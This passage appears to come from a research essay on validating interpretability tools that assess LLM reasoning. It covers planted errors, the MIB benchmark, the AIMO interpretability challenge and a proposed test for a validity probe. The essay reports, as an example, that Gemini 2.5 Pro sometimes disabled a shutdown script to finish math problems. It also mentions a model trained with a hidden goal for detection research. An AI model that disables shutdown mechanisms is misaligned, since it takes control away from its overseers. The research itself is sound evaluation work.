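All these tests need cases where the right verdict is known. Synthetic tasks are the easiest source because the researcher writes the rule, but the model may not use that rule. All 270 parenthesis models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, yet some learned to track nesting, some learned to count, and a few relied on the first symbol when tested on new strings. A researcher can avoid this problem by training a network to implement a chosen algorithm, but the network being studied is then artificial.

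For much harder material, a researcher can take a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, change one inference, and run Lean again to confirm that the proof now fails there. The change must introduce an error in logic, because Lean also rejects misspelled names. Martian, an interpretability company, recommends code as another source of test material, because researchers can run a program, inspect its intermediate values, and test whether a proposed explanation fits them.

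Researchers can test a detector by planting errors in ordinary traces. In the example of the company's age, they can change 39 to 49 and see whether the detector responds. However, the model would probably never have written 49 there, so the detector might only be responding to surprising text. The test therefore also needs a correct but equally surprising alternative, such as "3 × 13".

The last option is to test the tool on a model with a known flaw. In the Google DeepMind post on pragmatic interpretability, Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe an exercise in which one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and another group tried to discover it. For reasoning, someone could train a model to accept one invalid form of argument and see whether the tool finds it. A flaw added this way may be easier to find than one that develops naturally. Nanda, Engels and colleagues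 also warn that deliberately constructed models can have quirks that don't generalize.

### Existing benchmarks

Martian warns against "grading on a curve", which means comparing interpretability methods only with each other. If they are all weak, the best one can look impressive even when a simple prompt does better. Benchmarks help if they include strong alternatives, but few cover reasoning.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier benchmarks as controlled and mostly synthetic. RAVEL tests whether a method can separate different attributes of the same thing, so it is about facts. InterpBench tests whether a method can recover algorithms planted in small transformers. The third, MIB, comes closest to ordinary reasoning.

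Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering a multiple-choice question whose answer is in the prompt, and answering school science questions. One part of the benchmark scores how well a method finds the circuit, or set of components, that performs a task. The basic measure is:

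faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is how strongly the output favors the right answer over the answer to a matched prompt. Suppose m is 6 for the full model, 1 when the researchers replace the activations of every component, and 4 when they leave only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (4 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 0.6. The benchmark combines results for circuits of different sizes into two scores. One measures how well a method finds components that help the model. The other measures how closely the circuits match the full model's behavior, including the effects of components that hurt performance. The second score is more relevant to reasoning quality because an explanation of an error has to include its cause.

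Another part of MIB tests whether a method can find features that match the variables in an algorithm. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, while a method trained with examples of the variable did best. MIB is a good test of whether a method finds the right mechanism, but it doesn't test whether a tool can tell good reasoning from bad, and it uses no long traces.

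### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Štefánik and colleagues organized a competition with much harder problems, the AIMO interpretability challenge, which opened in July 2026. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is an annual contest for AI systems. Entrants in the challenge submit a program that receives a problem and the name of a model that solves it, then predicts whether the model would still succeed if the problem changed. They may use activations, weights, token probabilities or anything else they can measure. They must describe their method in a short report, but they don't have to explain the model's reasoning.

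The organizers rewrite each problem in up to seven ways. They reword it, rename its variables, move it to another setting, add irrelevant information, add typos, have an expert alter it, or have an expert make it unsolvable, in which case the right response is to say so. For some problems, they also wrote a program that computes the answer from the numbers in the problem, so they can generate new versions, such as a geometry question with different side lengths.

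A label depends on the model's largest loss of accuracy:

drop = max(accuracy on the original − accuracy on one type of rewrite)

The answer counts as robust if the drop is at most 0.10 and as spurious if it is at least 0.25. The organizers exclude cases where the drop falls in between or the model doesn't always solve the original. If a model always solves the original but solves only 60% of the versions with irrelevant information, the drop is at least 0.40, so the answer counts as spurious.

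The ranking uses accuracy, the share of cases a program classifies correctly. One track covers four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the main track adds gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model, at three levels of reasoning effort. In the organizers' tests, a simple probe reached 58% and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 58% is probably too high, because picking the best of many layers makes even a useless probe look slightly informative. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes averaged 50.1% across layers, and that the result fell to 55.2% when the layer was chosen using separate data.

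The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists December 11, 2026, as the date of the workshop where the organizers planned to present the final results. Ishraq and colleagues have described their entry to the competition. They trained probes to predict, from a model's activations on the problem alone, how long Qwen3.5-4B would reason about it, and classified problems with short predicted reasoning as robust. On the hidden validation cases, this was right for 10 of 14 in the small track and 14 of 21 in the main track, compared with 9 and 12 for giving each model a fixed answer. In each track, someone flipping a coin would do at least as well as the entry about 9% of the time.

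On 34 public cases for the small models, the probe got 28 right, compared with 24 for a rule based on problem length. This is better evidence that the activations helped, but the researchers had used the same cases when deciding to treat easy problems as robust. For gpt-oss-120b, which accounted for 11 of the 21 main-track cases, the entry didn't use activations.

The probe did badly on two of the six requirements. On an older set of mathematics problems, its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.35, so easier problems were now less robust. Ishraq and colleagues then steered Qwen along the probe's direction. If the length of Qwen's reasoning had followed the probe's reading, steering one way would have produced traces about 30 to 45% longer than steering the other way, but the measured difference was 0.1%. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a different intervention might still have an effect.

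The labels may be a more serious weakness than the probe. They agreed in all 20 pairs where two of the four small models had labels for the same problem. The challenge is meant to distinguish models that reason robustly from models that don't, but a program could do well by recognizing fragile problems and ignoring the model.

In a sample from the organizers, unsolvable versions decided 43% of the labels, while surface changes such as rewording and typos each decided 10% or less. This estimate comes from only seven problems, but if it holds, the labels mostly reflect whether a model notices a contradiction. That is a form of self-monitoring and worth measuring, but a model could solve the original problem by a sound method and still fail to notice that the new version is impossible.

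### Usefulness and understanding

Researchers disagree about what a tool should have to achieve. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to judge methods on concrete tasks and to try simple options first, such as prompting or reading the trace. They say their team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without knowing what a given error meant in practice. They learned more from tasks. For example, they had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but found that this was mostly false.

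They also describe a case where simple methods were enough and they didn't need to examine the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its trace suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published four months before the DeepMind post, defends work whose immediate product is understanding. Potts compares AI without theories to structural engineering without models of wind shear, and argues that deep causal theories eventually lead to new techniques and products. One reader raised a related objection in reply to the DeepMind post: Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. A requirement to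 show a payoff within ten years might have ruled out their work.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Potts also wants interpretability to deliver more concrete improvements, and admits to having no success story in AI safety. Nanda and colleagues accept understanding as a goal, provided researchers test it with a prediction that could fail. Potts co-authored the study by Huang and colleagues, which ran such a test. The remaining disagreement is mainly about when to test. Nanda and colleagues suggest exploring for about two weeks before looking for a task that could validate the idea, but that may be too little time for a new theory.

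For tools that claim to measure reasoning quality, prediction on new inputs is a better common standard than either usefulness or a satisfying explanation. Usefulness alone is too weak because a probe that lets a model stop early saves tokens whether it detects sound reasoning or an easy problem. And if an explanation of how a model reasons predicts nothing new, nobody can test whether it is wrong.

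### A test for a validity detector

Developers might train a probe on model-written logic problems to read a model's activations at the end of a deduction and score whether the deduction follows from the earlier steps. A test of this probe would begin with arguments that separately vary validity, the truth of the premises and the truth of the conclusion.

| Premises | Conclusion | Valid | Invalid |
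|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | All sparrows are birds; all birds are animals; so all sparrows are animals | All sparrows are animals; all birds are animals; so all sparrows are birds |
| At least one false | True | All sparrows are fish; all fish are birds; so all sparrows are birds | All sparrows are birds; all animals are birds; so all sparrows are animals |
| At least one false | False | All sparrows are fish; all fish are plants; so all sparrows are plants | All sparrows are plants; all fish are plants; so all sparrows are fish |
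| True | False | Impossible | All sparrows are animals; all fish are animals; so all sparrows are fish |

The researchers write 200 arguments for each of the seven possible groups and confirm the labels with a theorem prover. The examples use one valid and one invalid form, but the real test needs many forms, including some that weren't in the probe's training data. Otherwise the probe could succeed by recognizing templates. Each argument also has a paraphrase and a version with added words such as "therefore" and "clearly".

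These arguments are artificial, so the second part uses the model's own mistakes. The researchers find 300 points in logic puzzles where the model sometimes draws the right conclusion and sometimes a wrong one, and sample many continuations from each. They compare only continuations from the same point, which removes differences in difficulty. To test transfer, they use short algebra proofs and confirm with Lean which ones contain a broken step.

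The researchers compare the probe with four baselines: a language model of similar size trained on the same labels but given only the text, another given only the conclusion, a classifier that uses length and position, and the tested model's stated verdict. Before running anything, they decide that the probe must beat the best baseline by 0.05 in AUROC on the tested model's own mistakes.

They also test prediction and causation. They use the probe's score on one argument to predict how often the model will judge 20 new versions correctly, and check whether this predicts better than the model's accuracy on the first version. Then they steer the model toward "invalid" at the end of one valid step in a longer trace. If the probe's direction represents validity, the model should recheck or abandon that step more often, but not its other steps, and it should not start answering "no" to unrelated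 questions. As a control, they steer the model by the same amount in a random direction.

If the probe fails only on algebra, it may still detect validity in simple logic. If it only matches the text-only model, it may be measuring validity, but it doesn't justify the extra work of reading activations. If steering makes the model say "no" to everything, the direction probably represents a negative answer.

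The strongest evidence against the probe would come from comparing the 200 valid arguments with false conclusions against the 200 invalid arguments that have true conclusions and at least one false premise. A perfect validity detector would have an AUROC of 1, and a perfect plausibility detector would have an AUROC of 0. Guessing would usually give between 0.44 and 0.56 with groups of this size. If the probe scored 0.95 on arguments where validity and plausibility agree but 0.30 here, it would be a plausibility detector.
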